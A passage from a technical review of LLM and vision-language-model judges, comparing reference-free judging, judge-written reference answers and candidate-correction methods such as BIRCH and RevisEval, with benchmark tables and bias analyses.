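Agreement over the whole five-point scale improved more. For both judges, Noe and colleagues report kappas of 0.20–0.30 without a reference and 0.45–0.55 with one. The kappa between two human annotators was 0.68. The reference may therefore have helped GPT-4o distinguish good responses from mediocre ones, even though it also made the judge score some harmless ones below the cutoff. The reference did not remove all leniency, though. With both the image and the reference, Gemini's average score for each of the five models was still 0.36 to 1.08 points higher than the human average.

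### Charts and exams

Small judges may not benefit even this much. *Judging the Judges* (Laskar, Islam and colleagues, 2025) tested open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on questions about charts. (The 2026 paper that tested padded and truncated answers has the same name but is a different study.) It compared pairwise judging with and without a reference for 11 of the models, and nine did slightly worse with the reference. Average accuracy was 57.2% with the reference and 59.1% without it, and the difference was not statistically significant.

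Laskar and colleagues conclude that these judges are robust with or without a reference. A non-significant difference doesn't show that the two settings are equal, but the published figures limit how much the reference could have helped. A 95% confidence interval for the reference's effect, calculated from those figures, runs from a loss of 4.7 points to a gain of 1.0.

There are several reasons not to read this as evidence that references are useless for charts:

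- Accuracy here means agreement with GPT-4o, not with people. If GPT-4o also judged with and without the reference, as the description of the study suggests, the standard changed between the two settings as well.
- The study counted a verdict in the wrong output format as an error. The two models with the largest losses, Qwen2-VL-2B (8.3 points) and Idefics-9B (7.6 points), were also the two that most often broke the format. A longer prompt may simply have confused them.
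- The judges rated informativeness and relevance as well as factual correctness, and a reference is most useful for correctness.

Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, found a much larger effect with stronger judges. The study used open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams, some with figures. Six versions of two commercial models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, graded the same answers to 12 questions under three conditions. With the official answer and the full grading criteria, the judges' reliability was 0.880, where 1 means that all the variation in scores comes from the answers rather than the judges. With only the official answer, it was 0.888. With neither, reliability fell to 0.628 and scores rose by 7.4% of full marks.

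The rise in scores fits the leniency that other studies found in judges without a reference. The fall in reliability is harder to interpret, because judges that compare answers with the same text will tend to agree with each other whether or not they are right, and Lin had no human graders to check them against. Still, the result suggests that a worked answer is a better choice than a list of criteria if a developer can provide only one grading aid.

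### When the reference is incomplete

A reference can be true and still leave out acceptable answers. The best measurements of this come from text-only questions. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) examined 624 short answers to factual questions. A language model had judged each answer right or wrong by comparing it with the dataset's reference answers. The model rejected 66 correct answers and accepted 5 wrong ones. Most of the mistaken rejections occurred where the references were incomplete.

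Some references cover only part of the question. In one case, the question is where a river begins and ends, and the reference gives only the end. Others omit a valid alternative answer or are out of date.

Another set of answers, the EVOUNA dataset from five question-answering systems, showed the same imbalance. The answers were already labeled by whether they agreed with the references, and human annotators independently looked up the facts. Feng and colleagues estimate that about 4% of the answers marked correct were actually wrong, while about 30% of those marked incorrect were actually right. Agreement with a reference was therefore strong evidence that an answer was correct, but disagreement was much weaker evidence that it was wrong.

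The proposed grader, FactForm, normally accepts an answer that matches a reference. If the answer doesn't match, FactForm uses a short note written from Wikipedia passages. The search for those passages uses only the question, so the candidate answer cannot influence it. The table compares FactForm with a judge that is given only the references and marks answers right or wrong. The strict error is the average credit withheld from correct answers, and the lenient error is the average credit given to wrong ones.

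| Grader | Strict error | Lenient error | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| References only | 0.198 | 0.027 | 0.112 |
| FactForm | 0.082 | 0.073 | 0.077 |

FactForm recovers many correct answers but accepts more wrong ones. On answers marked correct in the dataset, its average error is also higher than the reference-only judge's, at 0.244 compared with 0.192. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that a complete and current reference is hard to beat.

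For a question about a picture, the picture can serve the same purpose as the Wikipedia note. A judge could accept an answer that agrees with the reference and examine the image closely when the two differ. The text-only judge in VisionThink can't check the image. If its answer key omits a valid answer, it will tend to reject that answer every time, and training will make the model less likely to give it.

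A judge that has the image can still make the same mistake if its prompt treats the reference as the only acceptable answer. The low marks that judges gave harmless variations in FOCUS suggest that this happens even when people have checked the references.

### When several answers are acceptable

Even a correct and complete reference may not be enough to decide a pairwise comparison. Suppose the reference is "3", one candidate answers "three cups", and the other answers "three cups, two white and one blue". Both agree with the reference, but it doesn't help the judge check the extra detail or decide whether it is useful. Informativeness bias can therefore return as soon as both candidates have the right final answer.

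Open-ended requests have the opposite problem, because two good answers may have little in common. A reference description of the photograph might focus on the cups, while a candidate describes the teapot, the table and the light. A judge that looks for overlap with the reference will mark down a true description for choosing different details. Several references would make this less likely, but they could not cover every reasonable choice.

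A reference also doesn't determine how precise an answer has to be. FOCUS treats "a woman is in a vehicle" as a faulty version of "a woman is in a Tesla". If the Wikipedia note doesn't settle the matter, FactForm gives a less precise answer a hand-set score of 0.85 out of 1 before final adjustments. Either rule could be sensible, depending on whether the user wanted to know the make of the car. The person who writes the judging prompt has to decide which rule to use, because the judge cannot infer it from the reference alone.

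## Using the judge's own answer as the reference

The judge first answers the question from the image alone, then uses that answer as the reference when it compares the candidates in a separate call.

Zou and colleagues call this method Standard Ref. Their prompt for the first call reads like an ordinary chatbot prompt. It asks for a "clear, concise answer" and doesn't mention judging.

This method adds little compute when there are many candidates. The judge's answer depends only on the image and the question, so the judge can reuse it for every comparison on that question. Comparing ten models in pairs takes 45 judgments per question, and writing the reference adds one call. A corrected-candidate reference would add 45 calls, one for each pair.

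### Why the judge answers before it sees the candidates

In one of Zou and colleagues' examples, the picture shows an open book, and the question is what is written at the top of the left page. Candidate A gives the title that appears there. Candidate B describes both pages at length, places the title on the right page, and gives a photo caption as the answer. GPT-4o, judging without a reference, also placed the title on the right page and chose B. But when given only the picture and the question, it correctly read the title at the top of the left page. With that answer as the reference, it chose A.

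GPT-4o described the picture differently once B was in the prompt. If it had written its reference with B in view, it could have made the same mistake there. In the mathematics test by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 often copied the candidates' errors when it solved the problem and judged their answers in the same call.

A simple model shows what copying does. Suppose the judge accepts a candidate only if it matches the judge's own answer. Let *p* be the probability that the judge answers correctly, and *m* the probability that a wrong answer from the judge matches a wrong candidate. With the candidates hidden, the correct and incorrect rejection rates are

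$$\mathrm{CRR} = 1-(1-p)\,m, \qquad \mathrm{IRR} = 1-p$$

Suppose the judge can see the candidate, copies its answer with probability *k*, and otherwise answers as before. Copying multiplies both rejection rates by 1 − *k*. If *p* is 0.7, *m* is 0.3 and *k* is 0.2, the judge rejects 73% of wrong answers instead of 91%, and 24% of right answers instead of 30%. It accepts more right and wrong answers alike, which is the pattern Cai and colleagues found with plausible explanations.

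### The text-only precedent

In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested the method on many more judgments than the 20 in the MT-Bench paper, again without images. They wanted to know whether a model that can answer a question can also judge other models' answers to it. Eleven models from the Llama, Gemini, Gemma and Mistral families judged answers from three weaker models, seeing one answer at a time and marking it correct or incorrect.

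The largest dataset was MMLU Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions on 14 subjects. Each judge made 4,200 judgments on it, from 100 questions per subject and three candidates per question.

The ordinary prompt already told the judge to solve the question step by step before giving a verdict, but with the candidate answer in view. Lin and colleagues divided the results by whether the judge had answered the question correctly on its own and whether the candidate was right. The table shows the scores on MMLU Pro, where 1 is perfect. (The study describes them as accuracy in one place and as F1 in another.)

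| Judge's own answer | Candidate answer | Average score of the 11 judges | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 0.94 | 0.90–0.97 |
| Right | Wrong | 0.62 | 0.46–0.75 |
| Wrong | Right | 0.71 | 0.60–0.85 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0.41 | 0.30–0.51 |

The judges were more accurate on correct candidate answers when they didn't know the answer themselves than on wrong candidate answers when they did know it. They tended to accept answers, and the share they called correct was 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the share that was correct. They often didn't use what they knew, much as in the response anchoring that Park and colleagues found with images.

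#### What the correlation measures

To measure how closely the accuracy of a judge's verdicts is related to the accuracy of its own answers, Lin and colleagues recorded three yes-or-no facts for each judgment. *G* is 1 if the judge's own answer was right, *J* is 1 if its verdict was right, and *A* is 1 if the candidate answer was right.

The plain correlation between *G* and *J* can make a judge appear to use its knowledge when it is guessing. A judge that accepts 90% of answers at random, without reading them, gives the right verdict on 90% of right candidates and 10% of wrong ones. Its own answers also tend to be right when the candidates are, because some questions are easy for both models. If 60% of candidates are right and the correlation between *G* and *A* is 0.4, then the correlation between *G* and *J* is about 0.32.

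Lin and colleagues therefore used the partial correlation, which removes the part that *A* accounts for:

$$r_{GJ\cdot A} = \frac{r_{GJ} - r_{GA}\,r_{JA}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{GA}^2)(1-r_{JA}^2)}}$$

This is zero for the guessing judge. A high value means that, among candidates of the same correctness, the judge's verdicts are right mostly on the questions it can answer.

With the ordinary prompt, the partial correlation on MMLU Pro averaged 0.23 over the 11 judges. When Lin and colleagues gave each judge a reference answer that it had written earlier, without seeing the candidate answer, the average rose to 0.53. Across the 11 judges and the three datasets they discuss most, the average rise was about 0.35.

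#### Did the judges become more accurate?

A higher correlation doesn't mean better judging, because the correlation rises when the judge makes fewer mistakes on questions it can answer but also when it makes more mistakes on questions it can't. For example, rejecting every correct candidate answer whenever the judge's own answer was wrong would produce a very high correlation.

Some of the highest partial correlations are also nearly automatic. In the tasks from MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, the "question" is a comparison of two chatbot replies, and the "answer" is A, B or a tie. The judge's reference is therefore its own earlier verdict on the same comparison, and the judge only has to check whether another model's verdict matches. The partial correlation for Llama 3.1 405B on the MT-Bench writing questions rose from 0.44 to 0.93, but this mostly means the model stuck to its earlier choice.

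The MMLU Pro scores are good evidence that an answer written in a separate call works better than one worked out beside the candidate. When the judge's own answer was right and the candidate was wrong, scores rose from 0.46–0.75 to 0.78–0.97, with most above 0.90. Both prompts told the judge to solve the question before giving a verdict, so that instruction can't explain the improvement. The MT-Bench paper's difference of three verdicts was too small to establish that a separate call helps.

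When the judge's own answer was wrong, its scores fell. Using that answer as the reference improved judging on MMLU Pro only for judges that answered more than about half of the questions correctly. A break-even point near half means that the average loss on a question the judge got wrong roughly equals the average gain on a question it got right. Lin and colleagues expect the threshold to differ on other datasets.

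So the method made judges more accurate, provided they were good enough at answering the questions. The correlation rose for all 11 judges on MMLU Pro, which means it doesn't indicate which of them benefited. But it has a practical use: when judging depends on answering, a developer can choose a judge by testing how well the candidate models answer questions of the same kind, which is easier than testing how well they judge.

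Lin and colleagues caution that their results cover only single answers to questions with a clear solution, and that the method may not work for pairwise comparison.

### The test on images

Zou and colleagues tried the method on pairwise comparisons of answers about images. The table shows each judge's percent accuracy without a reference and the change in percentage points when it received its own answer or its own caption of the image.

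| Judge | MLLM-as-a-Judge, no reference | Own answer | Caption | VL-RewardBench, no reference | Own answer | Caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.45 | −1.31 | −0.66 | 61.12 | −0.70 | −1.76 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 66.92 | +1.42 | −0.02 | 56.25 | +1.59 | +0.40 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 67.63 | +1.58 | +0.41 | 57.55 | +1.66 | −0.22 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 65.28 | −2.10 | +1.45 | 59.46 | −0.25 | +0.48 |
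| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 65.35 | +0.86 | +0.32 | 56.01 | +1.94 | +1.06 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 56.21 | −2.93 | −1.52 | 44.76 | +1.83 | +1.48 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 58.95 | −0.93 | −0.07 | 48.83 | +1.36 | +0.46 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 59.19 | −0.08 | −0.12 | 54.72 | +0.73 | −0.23 |

When the judge used its own answer as the reference, accuracy rose in nine of the 16 combinations and fell in seven. Across all 16, the average change was a gain of 0.3 points, far less than the large improvements that the best text-only judges showed on wrong answers.

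Many of these changes could be due to chance. If the reference altered the verdict on 15% of pairs, a change would have to exceed about 0.9 points on MLLM-as-a-Judge, or just over 2 points on VL-RewardBench, to be distinguishable from noise. By that standard, both Gemini models improved on MLLM-as-a-Judge, and GPT-4o, Llama and LLaVA-1.5-13B got worse. Six of the eight changes on VL-RewardBench are gains, but none of the eight exceeds the threshold.

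The difference between the benchmarks makes sense. In most VL-RewardBench pairs the judge has to find a false claim, and a reference should help with that. In most MLLM-as-a-Judge pairs, people preferred the more informative answer.

It is harder to explain why the Gemini models gained and GPT-4o and Llama lost. Judging by the text-only results, the difference may depend on how often each judge's own answer was right, but Zou and colleagues don't report this. Many of the questions are also open requests, such as describing a picture, that have no single right answer.

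#### Where GPT-4o gained and lost

For GPT-4o, Zou and colleagues also give separate results for aligned pairs and for misleading pairs, where the more informative answer is the worse one. These are the figures on MLLM-as-a-Judge:

| Measure | No reference | Own-answer reference |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all pairs | 66.5% | 65.1% |
| Accuracy, aligned pairs | 85.3% | 80.7% |
| Accuracy, misleading pairs | 26.3% | 31.8% |
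| Informativeness bias | 59.0 points | 48.9 points |
| Length bias | 32.9 points | 16.9 points |

GPT-4o got about 140 more of the roughly 2,500 misleading pairs right, but about 240 fewer of the roughly 5,300 aligned pairs. Its overall accuracy fell even though its bias dropped by 10 points, so lower bias doesn't prove that a judge is better.

The balance depends on the mix of pairs. If *q* is the share of misleading pairs, the own-answer reference helps GPT-4o when

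$$5.5\,q > 4.6\,(1-q)$$

which means when *q* is above about 46%. The benchmark's share is 32%. On an equal mix, GPT-4o's accuracy would rise from 55.8% to about 56.3%, which is still barely better than guessing.

The same figures look less encouraging when restated as how often GPT-4o picked the more informative answer. With its own answer as the reference, that rate fell by about 5 percentage points in both groups, to 80.7% of aligned pairs and 68.2% of misleading ones. In signal detection terms, GPT-4o's threshold for picking the more informative answer rose by about 0.17 standard deviations, but its ability to tell when that answer was the better one hardly changed (*d′* fell from 0.42 to 0.39).

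The reference clearly corrected individual verdicts, as in the book example. Across the whole benchmark, however, it mainly made GPT-4o less likely to prefer informative answers in general. The answering prompt may contribute to this by asking for a concise answer. A short reference looks more like a short candidate, so a judge that rewards resemblance to the reference will shift towards shorter answers. This would also explain why length bias fell by almost half.

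The Gemini models may have used their references better, since their overall accuracy went up, but Zou and colleagues give this breakdown only for GPT-4o.

### True details that the reference leaves out

Zou and colleagues attribute the losses on aligned pairs to what the judge's own answer omits. In one of their examples, the question is what the red signs in a street photograph mean. Candidate A says they are "No Entry" signs, which forbid vehicles to enter. People preferred Candidate B, which explains the same rule and adds that the signs stand at the beginning of the street, where approaching drivers can see them.

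GPT-4o's own answer described the signs as circular with a white bar and correctly gave their meaning, but did not mention where they stood. With this answer as the reference, GPT-4o chose A and criticised B for "speculative details", giving the position of the signs as its example. It claimed that the image did not support this detail, although the photograph was in the prompt. In a similar case, a judge rejected an answer for correctly stating the position of a "No Stop" sign.

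In both examples, the reference omitted the rejected detail but didn't contradict it, and the judge treated the omission as evidence against the claim. Judges in the FOCUS study by Khan and colleagues made a similar mistake with supplied references, marking down harmless variations of a correct answer. The problem therefore lies partly in how judges use references, whoever writes them. But it would occur more often with the judge's own answer than with a comprehensive reference, because the judge is only trying to answer the question and has no reason to cover everything a candidate might mention.

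Some of the rejected details are less clear-cut than the position of a sign. In another example, the question is what make of car is on the left of the picture. Gemini-2.5-Flash identified a Volkswagen by its logo in its reference, then rejected a candidate that added that the car was electric or hybrid, inferring this from a charging cable. The inference is reasonable, and people preferred that answer. But the answer also included a sentence on what kinds of vehicle Volkswagen makes, which nobody had asked about. A user who only wanted the make might well prefer Gemini's verdict, so some of the accuracy that judges lose on aligned pairs reflects the annotators' preference for detail.

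Zou and colleagues also count a map question among these cases. Llama itself answered that the highlighted country is New Zealand, and it rejected a candidate that also named Australia. Zou and colleagues say the map highlights both. If so, Llama's answer missed part of what the question asked for, which is a different problem from leaving out a side detail.

One remedy would be to tell the judge that the reference may be incomplete and that it should use the image to check any claim the reference doesn't cover. Asking for a fuller answer in the first call might also help. Zou and colleagues tested neither, but in their comparison with image captions they did test a reference that isn't limited to the question.

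### A caption instead of an answer

In the caption baseline, the judge first describes the image and then receives that description along with the image, question and candidates. The caption, like the judge's own answer, is independent of the candidates, but it isn't an attempt to answer the question.

Giving the judge its own caption changed accuracy even less than giving it its own answer. With captions, accuracy rose in eight of the 16 combinations and fell in the other eight, with an average gain of 0.1 points and no change larger than 1.8 points. Accuracy was higher with the judge's own answer than with its caption in 11 of the 16 combinations.

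The park bench question asked for the park's name, so the judge wrote in its own answer that no sign in the picture gives it. The caption didn't mention whether a name was visible, and with the caption as its reference, the judge accepted candidate B's invented name. People and models seldom describe what a picture lacks, so a caption is a poor guide when the right answer is that the picture doesn't show something.

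According to Zou and colleagues, omissions in a judge's own answer make it reject true details, while omissions in a caption let it accept false ones. The reference's label may explain the difference. A judge may treat a "reference answer" as the standard that candidates must match, but a caption only as background. If so, changing the label could change the judge's strictness even if the reference's text stayed the same. The evidence for the contrast is thin, though, because it comes from individual examples, and Zou and colleagues don't report the captions' results on aligned and misleading pairs separately.

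### Telling the judge to answer first

A developer could try to get the same benefit from one call by instructing the judge to answer the question before judging. Cai and colleagues tested this on ten judges in JUPE, using answers with persuasive explanations. Their instruction, which they call self-verification, adds one sentence to the judging prompt: "Determine your own answer before verifying the candidate."

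This differs from an own-answer reference in two ways. The candidate and its explanation are already in the prompt, so both can influence the judge's own answer. The judge also never writes its answer down, because the prompt tells it to output only the letter of its verdict. The models' reasoning was set to the lowest available level, so they had little room to work out an answer before giving that letter. The test therefore shows the effect of the instruction but provides little evidence about the two-call method.

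Cai and colleagues report that instructing judges to answer first increased their rejection of wrong answers by 13%. This is a relative change, since they also describe the rise from 24.4% to 30.4% with the instruction to be conservative as 25%. Answering first therefore raised the rejection rate from 24.4% to about 27.6%, and the judges still accepted more than 70% of the wrong answers.

They also report that acceptance of right answers rose by 12%, but this is compared with judging without any explanation. The explanations alone had already made the judges more accepting, and adding the instruction to them slightly lowered acceptance of right answers. The incorrect rejection rate was 11.3% without the instruction, and the published percentages imply that it was about 13–14% with it.

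Both rates rose, which suggests that the judges became stricter rather than more discerning. Discriminability, calculated from these averages, stays at about 0.5 when judges are told to answer first. The results varied between judges, and Cai and colleagues advise testing such instructions on each model before relying on them.

Their data also allow a rough estimate of how much it would help against persuasive explanations if judges actually used their own answers as the reference. On the easy questions, the judges rejected only about 77% of wrong answers that came with a persuasive explanation. But they answered 93% of these questions correctly themselves, and a wrong candidate can't match a right answer. If they had rejected every candidate that didn't match their own earlier answer, they would have rejected at least 93% of the wrong ones. On the main set, the judges answered only 52.1%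 of the questions correctly. The same rule would still catch many wrong answers there, but it would also reject every right answer to a question that the judge had got wrong.

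## Correcting the candidates to make the reference

A judge that uses its own answer as the reference tends to reject true details that the answer leaves out. Zou and colleagues try to prevent this by having the judge build the reference from the candidates. They call the method BIRCH, short for Balanced Informativeness and Correctness with a Truthful Anchor. It has three steps:

1. The judge checks each candidate against the image and corrects or removes claims that the image doesn't support.
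2. It merges the two corrected answers into one reference.
3. In a new call, it compares the original candidates with this reference and picks the better one.

In Zou and colleagues' example, candidate B identifies an aircraft as a Boeing 747, which can't be confirmed from the image. In step 1, the judge replaces this with "a commercial airliner" and adds that the exact model cannot be confirmed. In step 2, it merges the corrected versions of A and B into the reference. In step 3, it compares the original answers with the reference and can detect that "Boeing 747" goes beyond what the reference supports. Without a reference, it might have counted the model name as a useful extra detail.

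The first two steps happen in a single call. The judge is prompted to act as an editor, change an answer only where necessary, and keep its style and tone. When both answers make the same point, the judge should keep the version that is more accurate, helpful, relevant, comprehensive, creative and detailed. Most of those criteria describe informativeness, so the merging instructions could bring back some of the preference the method is meant to remove.

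The judge writes both corrected answers before merging them, but only the merged text goes into the second call. That text doesn't systematically record which candidate needed correcting, so the judge has to work this out again. MJ1, the judge model of Kumar and colleagues, avoids this problem because it checks the claims and gives its scores in a single reply.

### Details that an own answer leaves out

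In the street-sign example from the previous section, GPT-4o rejected the better answer because it mentioned where the signs stood and GPT-4o's own answer had not. With BIRCH, GPT-4o's reference placed the signs at the entrance to the street, where approaching drivers can see them, and GPT-4o chose the better answer. In the Volkswagen example, Gemini-2.5-Flash kept the mention of the charging cable and the inference that the car was probably electric or hybrid, but dropped the sentence about what kinds of vehicle Volkswagen makes. It then chose the answer that people preferred.

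The candidates can also supply information the judge had missed. Llama's own answer to the map question included only New Zealand. After reading a candidate that also included Australia, Llama wrote a reference with both countries.

The same openness to the candidates can also make the reference a near copy of one of them. In another example, the question is which animal from a short list appears in a picture. One candidate answers "Boar", and the other adds that the boar is foraging at a feeding station in a dark forest at night. LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B corrected almost nothing, and its reference repeats the second answer nearly word for word. A judge that looks for resemblance to the reference will then choose that answer. This was the right choice here, but the judge would be just as likely to choose a long answer whose errors it had missed.

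### The text-only original

Revising candidates to make a reference began with text-only judging. In *RevisEval*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) argued that a reference is most useful when it resembles the answers being judged. They used GPT-4's answers to MT-Bench questions as references and picked whichever candidate was more similar. Their picks agreed with human preferences more often when the reference was closer to the candidates.

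In one of their examples, the question is which word group "happy" and "joyful" belong to. GPT-4's own answer was that they are synonyms. Using that as the reference, it faulted both candidates for not saying so and picked the worse one. The better candidate was "Emotions". When GPT-4 instead made the reference by revising the candidates, the reference was also "Emotions", and GPT-4 chose correctly.

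To compare two answers, their method picks one at random and asks the model to revise it. The model also sees the other answer, with a warning that it may be no better. The table shows the percentage of the time that GPT-4 agreed with the preferred choice on three sets of text comparisons.

| Reference | MT-Bench | AlpacaFarm | LLMBar | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2 | 70.9 | 72.6 | 74.9 |
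| GPT-4's own answer | 81.5 | 67.7 | 79.9 | 76.4 |
| Revised candidate | 83.0 | 72.9 | 79.0 | 78.1 |

The revised candidate beat GPT-4's own answer by the widest margin on AlpacaFarm, where many requests are open-ended. On LLMBar, which tests whether answers follow precise instructions, GPT-4's own answer did slightly better. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because LLMBar requests tend to have a single right answer.

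Their method takes two calls, so they also tested whether extra computation alone would help. Taking the majority vote of three reference-free judgments averaged 76.0%, about 2 points below judging with the revised reference.

On very hard science questions from the GPQA benchmark, revision made little difference to GPT-4o's accuracy, which was 69.4% without a reference and 70.9% with a revised one. Accuracy fell to 60.3% when GPT-4o used its own answer as the reference. The correct candidates were corrected versions of wrong answers, so the two candidates were similar in style. Revision avoided the harm caused by the judge's own answer, but a model can do little to correct someone else's solution to a problem it can't solve.

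Zhang and colleagues also tried two designs closer to BIRCH. When they asked the model for one revision based on both answers, it tended to force them together into a logically inconsistent text. When they had it revise each answer separately, each reference favored the answer it came from. They rejected both designs but give no accuracy figures for either.

BIRCH corrects the answers separately and then merges them. This may work better for images because true statements about the same picture cannot contradict each other, whereas two good essays may take incompatible approaches. Zou and colleagues did not test the random-choice design on images, so it is unclear which design is better there.

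### Accuracy on images

BIRCH improved all eight judges on both benchmarks. The table gives accuracy in percent and gains in percentage points, calculated from the published accuracies.

| Judge | MLLM-as-a-Judge, no reference | BIRCH | Gain | VL-RewardBench, no reference | BIRCH | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.45 | 75.78 | 9.33 | 61.12 | 66.95 | 5.83 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 66.92 | 73.37 | 6.45 | 56.25 | 61.08 | 4.83 |
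| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 67.63 | 73.37 | 5.74 | 57.55 | 61.49 | 3.94 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 65.28 | 75.12 | 9.84 | 59.46 | 64.52 | 5.06 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 65.35 | 71.17 | 5.82 | 56.01 | 60.01 | 4.00 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 56.21 | 59.48 | 3.27 | 44.76 | 47.32 | 2.56 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 58.95 | 61.54 | 2.59 | 48.83 | 52.03 | 3.20 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 59.19 | 63.11 | 3.92 | 54.72 | 57.45 | 2.73 |

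Zou and colleagues report a smallest gain of 2.73 points, but their figures include gains of 2.59 and 2.56. The average gain is 5.9 points on MLLM-as-a-Judge and 4.0 on VL-RewardBench.

All 16 gains are too large to be due to chance by the rough test used for the own-answer results, which assumed that the reference changed 15% of verdicts. If BIRCH changed 25% of verdicts, the two smallest gains on VL-RewardBench could be due to chance.

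BIRCH also beat the judge's own answer in all 16 combinations, by 0.7 to 11.9 points. Both methods use two calls to judge a pair, so the extra call doesn't explain the difference. The content of the reference must matter, though Zou and colleagues did not separate the effect of covering more details from the effect of correcting them. A future test could separate them by merging the candidates without correcting them and using the result as the reference.

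Always picking the more informative answer would score 68% on MLLM-as-a-Judge. None of the eight judges beat that without a reference, but five do with BIRCH. Phi-4 and the two older LLaVA models still fall short.

BIRCH takes about twice as long as judging without a reference. On one A100 graphics processor, LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B took 3.87 seconds per pair without a reference and 7.47 seconds with BIRCH. For all 7,756 pairs in MLLM-as-a-Judge, that would mean about 16 hours instead of 8. Zou and colleagues say that many other judging methods need several extra calls. But the judge can reuse its own answer for other pairs, which it can't do with a BIRCH reference.

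### Which verdicts improved

Zou and colleagues report separate results for five judges on aligned pairs, where the more informative answer is better, and on misleading pairs, where it is worse. In each cell below, the first figure is without a reference and the second is with BIRCH. The last column, *d′*, is calculated from the two accuracies and measures how well the judge distinguishes the two kinds of pairs.

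| Judge | Accuracy, aligned pairs | Accuracy, misleading pairs | Informativeness bias | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.3 → 90.1 | 26.3 → 45.3 | 59.0 → 44.8 | 0.42 → 1.17 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 82.2 → 86.6 | 29.3 → 50.7 | 52.9 → 35.9 | 0.38 → 1.13 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 79.9 → 83.4 | 39.3 → 52.0 | 40.6 → 31.4 | 0.57 → 1.02 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 80.4 → 82.9 | 33.3 → 46.2 | 47.1 → 36.7 | 0.42 → 0.86 |
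| Phi-4-multimodal | 68.6 → 71.9 | 39.1 → 44.4 | 29.5 → 27.5 | 0.21 → 0.44 |

Every judge became more accurate on both kinds of pair. GPT-4o got about 470 more misleading pairs and about 250 more aligned pairs right. When it used its own answer as the reference, its losses on aligned pairs had exceeded its gains on misleading ones.

The last column shows how the two methods differ. Both made GPT-4o slightly less inclined to pick the more informative answer, raising its threshold by 0.17 standard deviations with its own answer and 0.14 with BIRCH. But *d′* was almost unchanged at 0.39 with its own answer, while BIRCH raised it to 1.17, meaning GPT-4o became much better at telling useful detail from misleading detail, at least as these labels define them.

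The drop in informativeness bias understates this improvement because GPT-4o's 4.8-point accuracy gain on aligned pairs raises the bias score. Without that gain, the bias would have fallen to 40.0 points instead of 44.8.

Even so, GPT-4o picks the wrong answer in more than half of misleading pairs. Gemini-2.5-Flash does best on them, with 52.0% accuracy, barely above chance. On an equal mix of the two kinds of pair, GPT-4o's accuracy would rise from 55.8% to 67.7%. But the judge would still be unreliable for a developer who expects many detailed wrong answers, for instance when it provides the reward in training.

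### Why some judges gain less

The two older LLaVA models and Phi-4 gained the least. Zou and colleagues attribute the LLaVA results to weak vision, since a judge has to see an error to correct it. They say Phi-4's informativeness bias was already small, so it had less room to improve.

The explanation for Phi-4 isn't convincing. Without a reference, Phi-4 was right on 39.1% of misleading pairs and Gemini-2.5-Flash on 39.3%, so they had almost the same room for improvement. But Gemini gained 12.7 points on those pairs and Phi-4 gained 5.3. LLaVA-1.6-34B had the largest known bias of any judge and one of the smallest gains. A judge's ability to find and fix errors seems to matter more than the size of its bias.

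A weak judge might write a poor reference or fail to use a good one. An experiment on text by Zhang and colleagues helps separate these possibilities. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, to judge with and without references. It averaged 59.9% without a reference, 65.9% with references revised by a Llama model, and 70.4% with references revised by GPT-4. The small judge could therefore use better references than a model of its own size could write.

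The same may be true for images. If so, a developer could have a stronger vision-language model correct the candidates and a cheaper one compare them. The judge would then no longer write its own reference, and the developer would have to pay for a call to the stronger model for every pair.

### Errors that survive the correction

In one failure that Zou and colleagues report, the question is how many likes Charli D'Amelio had in a chart of TikTok users. Candidate A correctly answers 5,200 million. Candidate B answers 5.2 million and adds that she is first on the list in the figure. GPT-4o writes 5.2 million in its reference, says this is evident from the bar chart, and then chooses B because it matches.

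The candidates contradict each other here, so the judge had to decide which was right before merging them. It did this with both answers in the prompt and no reference. This is the original reference-free judgment made at an earlier step, and a judge prone to the response anchoring that Park and colleagues describe can make the same mistake there.

Zou and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have misread the chart or may still have been influenced by the more informative answer while correcting it.

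Zhang and colleagues argue that errors that survive revision should do little harm. Suppose the first answer contains an error *E* and two good passages, and the second contains the same two passages and a third good one. A successful revision removes *E* and keeps all three good passages, so the reference matches the second answer. If *E* survives, the reference contains *E* and all three good passages. It is then equally close to both answers, and the judge does no worse than it would without a reference.

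The argument works only if the reference can include both the error and the correct information. It can't sensibly give the number of likes as both 5,200 million and 5.2 million. If the judge keeps the wrong figure, the reference omits the right one and favors the wrong candidate. BIRCH's judging prompt also describes the reference as reliable and accurate, so an error may seem more credible even when the correct information is included.

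How often judges make such mistakes depends on how well vision-language models correct answers. *VISCO* (2024) tested 24 of them on critiquing and correcting reasoning about images. Human-written critiques improved the corrections considerably, but model-written ones helped less and sometimes made the results worse. The models often did not check what an answer said about the image, and tended not to mark steps as wrong. Both tendencies would leave false claims in a BIRCH reference.

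Criticism and correction improved by up to 13.5% when the models went back to the image to verify each piece of information. The judge in BIRCH is prompted to search carefully for mistakes, but not to check the claims one at a time. Adding that instruction might produce better references but make the first call longer.

Some evidence also favors BIRCH. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) tested 14 open text models by placing identical errors either in the user's prompt or in the model's own earlier output. The models reliably corrected errors in the prompt but often missed the same errors in their own output. BIRCH puts the candidates in the prompt, which is the easier case. But the experiment did not involve images, and a model may correct a faulty argument more readily than a false description of a picture.

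### A good reference that the judge doesn't follow

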